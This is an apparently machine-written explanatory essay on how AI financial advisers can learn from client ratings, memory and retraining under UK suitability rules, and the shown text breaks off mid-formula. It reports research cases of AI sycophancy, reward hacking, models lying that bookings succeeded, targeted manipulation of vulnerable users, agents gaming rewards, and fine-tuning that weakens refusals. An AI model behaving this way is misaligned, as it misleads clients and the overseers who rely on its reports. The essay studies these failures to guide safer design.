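# Which parts of an AI advisory system may learn from its clients

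## What an AI advisory system is made of and how its parts can learn from clients

An AI advisory system answers clients' questions about their own finances, legal position or health and recommends what they should do. A large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, writes the answers. The firm that runs the system adds standing instructions, reference documents, records about each client, rules on what the system may recommend, and filters that check answers before they go out. The advisory system includes the model and all these additions, and a component is any part that the firm can change without changing the rest.

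Clients can change some components just by using the product. Correcting a fact or rating an answer can change later answers, for that client or for others. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which component changed and on the legal duties that apply to the advice.

### What makes advice regulated

Regulated advice is advice that the law allows only under set duties. The UK's investment rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes and enforces, are a good example. Under the FCA's glossary entry *personal recommendation*, a recommendation to an investor to buy, sell or hold a particular investment is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for her or bases it on her circumstances, and does not issue it exclusively to the public. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article from a Gibraltar law firm, places such advice at the highest of several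 levels. The lowest is financial education, which explains how things work. Next is guidance, which helps a person understand her options, and then targeted support, which the FCA introduced in April 2026 and which lets a firm suggest ready-made options to groups of people in similar circumstances. A chatbot can move from the lowest level to the highest in one conversation, starting by explaining a savings account and ending by recommending one. According to the FCA's guidance on where regulation begins, the medium should not affect the classification.

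A firm that makes personal recommendations must ensure they are suitable, meaning that they fit the client's circumstances, goals and ability to bear loss. The FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability*, a rulebook chapter that carries over much of the EU's investment-services directive, requires the firm to find out about her knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Her financial situation includes her ability to bear losses, which is how much she could lose and still pay her bills, and her objectives include her risk tolerance, which is how much loss she is willing to accept. A recommendation must respect both limits, and the firm must not recommend anything without the necessary information. It may rely on what she tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. For advice outside that chapter, the FCA's *COBS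 9.2 Assessing suitability* imposes a similar duty and refers firms to extra guidance on pension transfers.

The firm must also document its advice. It gives a retail client a suitability report, normally before the transaction, that explains how the recommendation fits her, and it keeps the report with the date and time of the advice and the name of the investment. If the advice turns out badly, the client of an authorised firm can seek redress. All of this still applies when the advice is automated, because the firm remains responsible for the suitability assessment. US law is similar. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that brokers must still act in the customer's best interest, and investment advisers still owe fiduciary duties, when software generates the recommendation. Users of general-purpose chatbots have no such protection, though about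 26% of the consumers surveyed for Sheldon Mills's *The Mills Review* (2026), a study for the FCA, trust those tools for financial advice.

A changing system first causes trouble in record-keeping. A firm that has to justify a recommendation a year later needs to know what the client's record, the rules and the instructions contained when it made the recommendation.

### The components

A typical advisory system has nine components that matter to learning.

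- The model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which text the model produces from a given input.
- The training data and reward model shape those weights: the developer trains the model on example conversations, and the reward model, a second model, scores answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
- The system instructions are the text that the firm places in front of every conversation to set the assistant's role, tone and limits.
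- The document library holds the guides, product sheets and internal notes that the software searches for passages to put before the model.
- The client profile is the structured record of a client's circumstances, goals and risk tolerance on which advice must rest.
- The conversation memory consists of notes or past messages that the system stores and feeds back to the model in later sessions.
- The suitability rules and product list state which investments the firm offers and which clients may hold them, in a form that ordinary program code can check.
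- The safeguards screen each draft answer and block or amend it if, say, a required warning is missing.
- Human escalation is the route by which a case passes to a human adviser, together with the conditions that trigger it.

Only the weights and the reward model change through training. The rest is text, data or ordinary code, which staff or software can overwrite in seconds. Before each answer, the product combines the system instructions, the profile, some memory notes, a few passages from the library and the client's question into one input, and the model writes its answer from that. A changed sentence in any of these sources can therefore change the advice, and the answer may not show which sentence was responsible.

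### Learning channels

A learning channel is a route by which something in a client interaction changes what the system does later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper on how AI agents learn from experience, offers a compact notation for this. Write θₙ for the model weights after n updates, sₙ for everything that the surrounding software stores between interactions, and eₙ for new experience, such as a conversation and the client's reaction to it. Learning is then an update rule U:

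U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁)

If the developer has frozen the weights, the rule becomes U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), and all learning takes place in s. The definition counts a change in either θ or s as learning, which suits an advisory system, but it is too coarse for regulated advice. It uses s for both one client's pension figure and an instruction that governs every client, and it omits the person who approves the update.

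Five questions describe each channel through which an AI advisory system can learn from clients: what signal enters, where the system stores it, whom the resulting change affects, how fast it takes effect, and who approves it. The signal may be a fact, a preference, a rating, or behaviour such as abandoning a conversation. A client-specific change alters later advice to one client only, while a shared change alters advice to everyone. In some channels nobody approves the change; software writes it and the next conversation uses it. Others go through compliance review, the documented check and approval that a firm requires before a change reaches clients.

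How quickly a system changes and how many clients the change affects are separate questions. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for designing safe language-model systems, recommends that the operator first put new information into retrieval or memory, watch how the system uses it, and move only stable patterns into the weights, after testing that nothing else has broken. Its lesson is that "fast local change need not imply immediate global change". This is sound but incomplete, because storing a change outside the weights does not make it local. An automatic edit to the system instructions leaves the weights unchanged but can affect every client by the next message.

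### Three signals from one client

Suppose a UK firm runs an assistant that recommends how clients should invest their retirement savings. One client is 58 and plans to retire at 65. She tells the assistant that her former employer's pension will pay her £9,000 a year, but the firm has £12,000 on file. After twelve months of rising markets, she writes that she wants to take more risk. When the assistant warns her that a fall in share prices shortly before retirement could permanently reduce her income, she clicks the thumbs-down button.

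The pension figure belongs in the client profile, where it improves every later recommendation to her. The FCA's rules require a firm with a continuing client relationship to have procedures for keeping such information up to date. She may have misread her statement, but that would affect only her own advice, and checking the statement would correct it. A mismatch with the scheme's records could also send the case to a human adviser, which would take only the adviser's time. A second copy in conversation memory is less tidy, because the two can disagree after the next correction. Her figure could mislead other clients if software turns corrections into shared notes. A line in the document library stating that this employer's scheme pays £9,000 would be false for a colleague with a longer career there, and the assistant could repeat it to him as the firm's own information. The same line could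 end up in the system instructions. If the conversation enters the training data, her figure may leave a trace in the weights that the firm cannot easily remove. The figure should not change the suitability rules or the safeguards, because one client's income is no reason to change a limit that applies to others.

It is harder to decide where the system should record her wish for more risk. The firm can raise the risk tolerance in her profile once it has checked that a good year has not merely made losses hard for her to imagine. Her wish does not raise her ability to bear losses. The year's gains improve that ability, but her expected pension has just fallen by £3,000 a year, which reduces it. Conversation memory does not keep this distinction. The model receives a free-text note that the client "wants more risk" at the start of each session, possibly without the figures that limit it, and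 the suitability rules have to catch any recommendation that is too risky. They can do so only if client behaviour has not loosened them as well, for instance through software that adjusts thresholds to match what clients accept. Her wish is also a good reason to refer her to an adviser who asks what has changed, provided the system does not treat her stated confidence as grounds for skipping the referral.

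Clients' requests for more risk are also dangerous when they change components that all clients use. Rising markets lift most portfolios at once, so many clients will ask for more risk in the same month. If their requests feed into the library, the instructions or the training data, the assistant will steer everybody towards shares after prices have risen, including clients who never asked.

Stored notes can also lead a system to skip checks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares learning through the model's input with learning through its weights, found that retained experience saves an agent from repeating exploration but can encourage it to skip checks that the current task needs. The paper studied agents carrying out tasks, and advice may differ. But an assistant with a note that the client "has confirmed her appetite for risk" could plausibly fail to ask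 her about it the following year.

The thumbs-down carries the least information of the three signals and can do the most damage. She may have found the warning wrong, repetitive, badly worded, or true and unwelcome, and one click does not distinguish these. It tells the firm nothing about her pension or her capacity for loss, so it has no place in the profile. Its other destinations differ like this:

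| Where the thumbs-down goes | Whom it affects | How fast it acts | Who approves | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log that staff read | Nobody until staff act | Days or weeks | Staff | The firm learns whether the warning was wrong or badly put |
| Conversation memory | This client | Next session | Nobody, unless the firm adds a check | Warnings to her become clearer, or disappear |
| System instructions or library, rewritten by software from ratings | Every client | The next conversation | Nobody, unless the firm adds a check | Warnings soften for people who needed them |
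| Reward model, then weights | Every client | The next training run | Whoever releases the new weights | The model writes fewer warnings, perhaps on other subjects too |
| Safeguards, suitability rules or escalation conditions, retuned to reduce complaints | Every client | As soon as the new setting is live | Nobody, unless the firm adds a check | Unsuitable advice passes, and fewer cases reach an adviser |

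Learning from clients through the reward model pushes a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, as with a fixed look-up table. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after the change. The paper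 places products on a spectrum between the two and divides adaptation into a learning stage, which determines how the algorithm will change, and an updating stage, which puts the new version into use.

The distinction works for an image classifier that reads scans, because the algorithm is nearly the whole product. Neither word fits the retirement-savings assistant. Suppose the developer has frozen the model's weights, and the client asks in January and again in June how much she should hold in shares. By June the profile, the memory and a library document have changed, and so has the answer. If "input" means her question, the system is not locked. If "input" means all the text that the product assembles for the model, the model is locked, because the same weights process whatever text they receive (leaving aside the randomness with which language models usually choose their words). Both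 readings are correct, because the first describes the whole product that advises her and the second describes one component of it.

Memory notes also don't fit the division into learning and updating. When those stages are separate, a manufacturer can test the new version between them and, if necessary, stop it. A memory note goes into use as soon as the software writes it, with no new version and no obvious moment for a check.

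*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much a system with frozen weights can learn in this way, using 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, each run four times. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between runs. A second agent, built on the same frozen model, was told after each task only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule for the future. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, success-or-failure feedback alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and adding these corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The agent given corrections also succeeded at least once on 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

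These figures are probably better than everyday use would produce, because the agents repeated the same tasks, the feedback was always right, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The experiment still shows that behaviour can change a great deal while the weights stay the same. Applying the five questions also shows that every agent connected to the memory system can read the same store, across users and sessions, and that no human reviewed new entries, although automatic filters screened them. In an advisory firm, that would be a shared change without compliance review. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, concludes that such agents adapt mostly through retrieval and stored state, so the design is not unusual.

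An advisory system can change while its model stays frozen, because stored text can lead it to give a client in June different advice from a client in January. Some lawyers resist calling this learning. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind The Gap* that a product that feeds stored text back to a frozen model is managing records. They say "the system has not changed at all", and that laws treating it as self-modifying may require re-certification for changes that never happened. They are right that the weights have not changed and that a corrected pension figure should not send a product back to its regulator. But they also want scrutiny of what developers store, what the search retrieves and what the instructions tell the model to do with it, and these are the parts of the system that change.

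The term "locked" is still useful if it is applied to each component separately. A component is fixed if client interaction cannot alter it and it changes only through compliance review. For example, the suitability rules can be fixed while the client profile changes every week. Freezing the model's weights does not guarantee that the rules stay fixed or that the profile changes.

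## Training the model on clients' ratings and conversations

When the retirement-savings client gives a warning a thumbs-down, the system saves the conversation, the answer and the rating in a database. The model's weights change only if the firm or its model supplier later trains on such records.

### From a thumbs-up to new weights

The developer first collects ratings, which few users give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction as the rating for its Meta AI chatbot. Users attached one to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Training on ratings therefore relies on the opinions of a small minority, given when they feel like it.

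Next, the developer turns the ratings into training data. This is usually preference data, which has two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. A client's rating doesn't fit this form because she saw only one answer. The developer can pay annotators to compare pairs, or can train on single answers labelled "liked" or "not liked". Han and colleagues used a million single answers and raised the share with a Love reaction to 10% so that there were enough liked answers to learn from.

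The developer then trains a reward model on these labels. For pairs, the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used to improve Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y in conversation x, the estimated probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

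P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. When users rate answers one at a time, the reward model estimates the chance that a user will like the answer. Either kind of reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, so the developer can train on far more answers than people could judge.

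The fourth step is reinforcement learning. The advising model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software uses the scores to adjust the advising model's weights. Han and colleagues had their model write four answers to each prompt and used the best one for the update. They also penalised the model for departing too far from its original behaviour.

Finally, the developer releases the new weights, often after an A/B test that gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everybody else's. Every client then gets the changed model, including those who have never rated anything.

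Developers can also train on the conversations themselves. In supervised fine-tuning, they select good answers, partly by using ratings, and train the model to produce similar ones. Nie and colleagues generated several answers to real users' messages and added the highest-scoring answer to the training set if it passed a threshold. Conversations also contain personal facts that a trained model may later reveal, so training on them raises the problem of keeping clients' information separate.

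### How much weight a rating gets

Developers rarely train on users' ratings alone. They combine them with a primary reward, which might measure accuracy, helpfulness and safety as trained annotators judge them. In its simplest form the combined reward is

R = R_primary + λ·R_feedback

where λ sets how much the ratings count. Suppose the retirement assistant can answer the client's request for more risk in two ways. A cautious answer explains what a fall in share prices would do to her income, and scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on ratings. An agreeable answer congratulates her on a good year and suggests more shares, and scores 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are 0.8 + 0.4λ and 0.5 + 0.9λ. At λ = 0.5 the cautious answer leads by 1.00 to 0.95. At λ = 0.7 it trails by 1.08 to 1.13. The agreeable answer wins once 0.5λ exceeds 0.3, which means once λ exceeds 0.6.

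In general, the switch happens where λ equals the cautious answer's lead on the primary reward divided by the agreeable answer's lead on ratings. The agreeable answer can therefore start to win even if the firm leaves λ unchanged. If the annotators behind the primary reward know little about pensions, they may miss what is wrong with the agreeable answer and give it 0.75 instead of 0.5. The cautious answer's lead then shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05, and the agreeable answer wins at any λ above 0.1.

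Han and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment. They trained three models that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each objective was trained on its own set of prompts, so these weights do not translate directly into λ. They then gave each model at least a million prompts from real users.

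| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the developer wanted). Users often gave a heart to a friendly farewell, so the most heavily trained model began inserting farewells in the middle of conversations. Both rating-trained models also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of those questions were only offers of further help, but losing the habit of asking would be a serious problem for an adviser that must find out about a client's circumstances before recommending anything.

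The reward model had two faults that would matter even more in advice. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a refusal a heart. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both rating-trained models. A warning about pension losses is like a refusal in that the client would rather not hear it.

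Nie and colleagues, working at the same company on a product meant to entertain, gave users' signals a smaller role. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering and made trained annotators' preferences the main reward. They used only two of the signals they tried, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation, and only to select training examples. Even so, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test of one version. The reward model built from user traffic had scored that version's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but the reward model built from internal testers' conversations had done so in only 43.7%. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has exploited errors in the reward model.

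### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a rating signal can contribute to a bad release. The update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Weakening the primary reward has the same effect as raising λ in the formula.

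Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on prepared questions without real users, and these offline evaluations generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their list of things to check did not include sycophancy, and no formal evaluation measured it. OpenAI chose to release the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

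The release began on 24 April and reached everyone on 25 April. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it rewrote the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

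The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a release did not make up for this weakness, since they dealt mostly with malicious users. A sycophantic adviser harms clients who have no malicious intent, such as one who asks for more risk after a good year.

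OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some users an early trial, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and proposed to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help a general chatbot more than a pension adviser, because a client can remain satisfied for years with a portfolio that is too risky for her.

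OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also mentions that memory sometimes made the effect worse. A firm can face this problem without training anything. If it rents a model under a contract that lets the supplier replace the version in use, it can receive a version shaped by the ratings of people who were never its clients.

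### Models that learn which users to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the well-rated and badly rated examples, then repeated the process with the new version. The conversations began from 128,000 starting situations of four kinds: users talking about their problems as if to a therapist, users booking tickets, users deciding whether to do something harmful, and users asking political questions.

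Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. The researchers then limited the users who would reward harmful encouragement to 2% of the therapy users, and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

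Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but it backfired in the booking task, where the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to show the damage, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were susceptible. Averages hide this kind of behaviour because an assistant that gives bad advice to 2% of clients can still give good advice to the other 98%.

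The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers admit that some of the ratings were unrealistic, and they designed the situations so that the model could game the feedback. They did get similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the targeting persisted when they no longer described the susceptible users as gullible. Real clients would also give clues to their susceptibility, and a model trained on ratings with the client profile in its input could learn, for example, that inexperienced investors respond well to reassurance.

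Later work has supplied some of the missing evidence from real people. Meta's live tests confirmed that training on real ratings produces reward hacking, although the result was excessive farewells rather than manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulation by assistants, summarises a study that bears more directly on advice. In that study, also from 2026, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This shows that people can give good ratings to an adviser that is steering them towards a worse choice, and a reward model trained on those ratings would reward the steering. Because the experimenters supplied the hidden objective, the study does not show that training on ratings produces manipulative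 advisers.

Ratings can also spread factual errors. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users, who can only rate the answers they receive, can make a shared model repeat incorrect information to others with a small amount of malicious feedback. A firm can't assume that honest ratings will cancel out false ones, because there may be few honest ratings on a subject that few clients ask about, such as the rules of one small pension scheme.

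### Why frequent retraining works better for code than for advice

Some products retrain on their users' behaviour many times a week, with good results. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and lets her accept it by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on programmers' acceptances and rejections. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

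Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is sensible for code, because an unwanted suggestion is mostly a distraction. Suppose a firm used the same reward for its warnings, with 0.75 for a thumbs-up, −0.25 for a thumbs-down and 0 for giving no warning. It would train its assistant to warn clients only if there was more than a 25% chance that they would like the warning, regardless of how much they could lose.

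Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for significant regressions. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor produced these figures itself, as it did those for Tab, but they measure behaviour that matters to its customers.

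Even here the model learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, since those examples didn't count against it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect in a live product than in a simulation, because real users trying to get work done will object.

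That argument depends on users noticing mistakes. A programmer can read and run the suggested code, is usually competent to judge the result, and can undo it if it's wrong. Composer receives feedback within about an hour. The retirement client has come to the assistant because she can't easily judge the advice. Her retirement is seven years away, and by then she may be unable to recover from a mistake. When she clicks thumbs-down on the warning, she knows how it makes her feel but not yet whether it was right.

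Waiting for the outcome would not reliably show the firm whether its advice was good either. A reckless portfolio can do well over seven good years, and a prudent one can lose money if markets fall just before she retires. Her result is a single noisy observation, and by the time it arrives, the model that advised her will have been out of use for years. Cursor, by contrast, can average over millions of small decisions and see their results the same day.

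Frequent retraining also conflicts with compliance review. Tab's training method needs data from the version currently in training, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can take the next training step. Nie and colleagues found that training Meta's chat characters on prompts from the latest model's traffic raised their measure of engagement depth by 10.6%, compared with prompts from earlier versions. A firm that reviews each version for a month gives up much of this benefit, but skipping the review means testing unreviewed versions on clients.

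Some parts of advisory work can be checked, as code can. If the assistant extracts a figure of £9,000 from a pension statement, the firm can check it against the scheme's records within days. Corrections to such figures are reasonable training data once staff have confirmed them and removed personal details. Clients' opinions about whether an explanation was clear may also be useful, provided reviewers confirm that the clearer version keeps any warnings in the original.

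For the recommendations themselves, the firm can ask qualified advisers to judge answers with the client's profile in front of them, and use clients' ratings only to choose which conversations the advisers read. More than one adviser should judge each answer. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on cases where three annotators agreed, but the improvement did not show up when they used one annotator's label per case. Training on such judgements is a shared change and needs compliance review before release. The firm should forbid any system in which clients' ratings change the weights automatically.

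### How harmless training data can weaken safety training

Training on clients' conversations is risky even without their ratings. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless material can undo much of that training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned several models on harmless everyday instructions and questions. After only 100 training examples, the share of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A firm that checked only whether its model still answered pension questions correctly could therefore miss the rise in unsafe answers.

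Choosing the training examples carefully did not prevent the damage to safety. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. This is evidence against one common explanation, that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pushing the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training.

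The researchers found that the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. In part of the final layer, fine-tuning increased the output's sensitivity to small weight changes 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Because the underlying knowledge survives, the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the unsafe answers without any training. LoRA, which uses less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights, also reduced the early damage. However, its protection weakened as the researchers used more data, and a year of client conversations would supply far more than 100 examples.

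Other recent studies also found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, but the size of the loss varied. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer training method, found that LoRA training on school mathematics problems reduced safety substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did. Medicine is a closer comparison to regulated advice. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger model's fell even more. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, one family of medical models was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while three others were less safe.

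A result from finance is more encouraging. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to detect breaches of financial rules in conversations. On general safety tests, its average score was slightly higher than the original model's, at 81.0 against 79.2 for users' questions and 82.4 against 79.6 for assistants' answers. But the model screens conversations and does not give advice, so the result supports training a separate safeguard on financial material more than it supports training the adviser.

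Most of these tests concern plainly harmful requests, which a retirement assistant will seldom receive. They do not show that fine-tuning would make it stop warning about investment losses. But training can weaken these warnings too, and a test of pension knowledge would not detect the change. The firm should therefore include safety examples in every training run and repeat its release tests on warnings and refusals, even if all the training conversations were harmless. It should also keep the suitability rules and safeguards outside the model, where training cannot alter them.

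## Remembering the individual client

Training on ratings changes the advice that every client receives. Memory lets an assistant change its advice to one client without any change to the model's weights, and the new advice can take effect in that client's next session. Suitable advice depends on current information about the client, so a firm can't just switch memory off. The firm has to decide what the assistant may remember and which memories may affect a recommendation.

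### How a remark becomes a memory

As Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues explain in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a memory system extracts short pieces of text from a conversation, stores them, retrieves them in a later conversation and inserts them into the model's input. Mem0, one of three commercial systems they tested, uses a language model to pick out statements worth keeping and stores them as plain text. Zep stores them as a graph that links related items, and MemOS adds details such as the period a statement applies to.

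Suppose the retirement-savings client writes that markets have done well and she wants to take more risk. The assistant replies that her smaller pension leaves less room for losses. She says she will think about it. The extraction step might reduce this exchange to "client wants more risk". At her next session, the software gives the model that line, and the model answers as if she had decided to take more risk.

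The firm can undo this more easily than it can undo training, since deleting the note removes its effect on later answers. But the note leaves out the warning and her hesitation, and the model can't recover them from it. Even a short note can change answers. In one of Bensal and colleagues' tests, Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens (words or parts of words), to the input and still changed more answers than the other two systems.

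The client profile has named fields, so ordinary program code can check that a pension figure is plausible and stop a recommendation if a required field is empty. Each field can record its source, its date and who confirmed it. When the client corrects her pension figure, the system keeps the old one in the history so that the firm can explain past advice, but uses only the new one in its calculations.

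Conversation memory suits information that should affect how the assistant talks to a client, for example that she likes to see figures in pounds or is waiting for a letter from her pension scheme. The firm can keep this memory separate from her profile by basing recommendations only on the profile. If she mentions in passing that her husband has stopped working, the software should ask about household income and update that field in her profile, because the next search may not find a note in conversation memory.

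The FCA requires firms to keep client information up to date, so some of this learning is compulsory. An assistant that kept using the £12,000 figure would give advice suited to a richer woman than the client. Risk preferences go out of date too. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) cites evidence that people's aversion to risk changes with age, with personal events such as a change in income, and with markets and the economy. A firm that forbade its assistant to learn anything about individual clients would give worse advice and probably break the rules.

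### Facts, stated preferences and inferred preferences

An assistant can learn facts about a client, preferences she has stated, and preferences that software has inferred from her behaviour. Each kind needs a different check before it affects a recommendation.

| What the assistant learns | Example | Check before it affects a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Her pension will pay £9,000 a year | Compare it with the scheme's statement or records |
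| Stated preference | She wants to take more risk | Show her the possible loss in pounds, ask again, and compare the answer with her earlier ones and with her ability to bear losses |
| Inferred preference | She dislikes warnings, so she may be comfortable with losses | Ask her; until she answers, the inference affects nothing |

The firm has to check the client's pension figure because it contradicts the one on file. While it waits for the pension scheme to reply, it can use the lower figure to calculate her ability to bear losses. If the lower figure turns out to be wrong, she will have spent a few weeks with a more cautious portfolio than necessary.

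Stated preferences are less reliable than they look, because people find it hard to describe their own tolerance for risk. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which the same investors completed six standard risk questionnaires and the results agreed poorly. It also cites evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical questions than with real money. One sentence in a chat is weaker evidence than any of those questionnaires. In 2017 Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed that automated advisers resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client. The retirement client's request contradicts the risk tolerance in her profile, so the firm should do the same.

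Inferences about a client need the most caution. In *AI in Wealthtech* (2025), Caiazza and Cao, two US lawyers, advise investment firms to test thoroughly whether preferences inferred from behaviour match the client's actual goals. They also describe a safer use, in which software detects that a client's behaviour no longer matches her stated risk profile and suggests that her plan may need updating. The inference then leads to a question, and her answer is a stated preference that the firm can check and record. If the software instead changed her portfolio based on the inference alone, nobody would have reviewed the change. Debevoise warns that using AI agents without meaningful human review creates significant risk under US securities rules.

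### How one number changes the portfolio

Most automated investment advisers use mean-variance analysis, which balances the expected return on a portfolio against the variance of that return. In its simplest form, the adviser chooses the fraction w of the client's savings to hold in shares so as to maximise

w(μ − r) − (γ/2)w²σ²

Here μ is the expected yearly return on shares, r is the return on a safe investment, and σ is the volatility of shares, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return. The client's risk aversion, γ, sets how heavily the formula penalises variance. The maximum lies where the derivative with respect to w is zero, so μ − r = γwσ², which gives

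w = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

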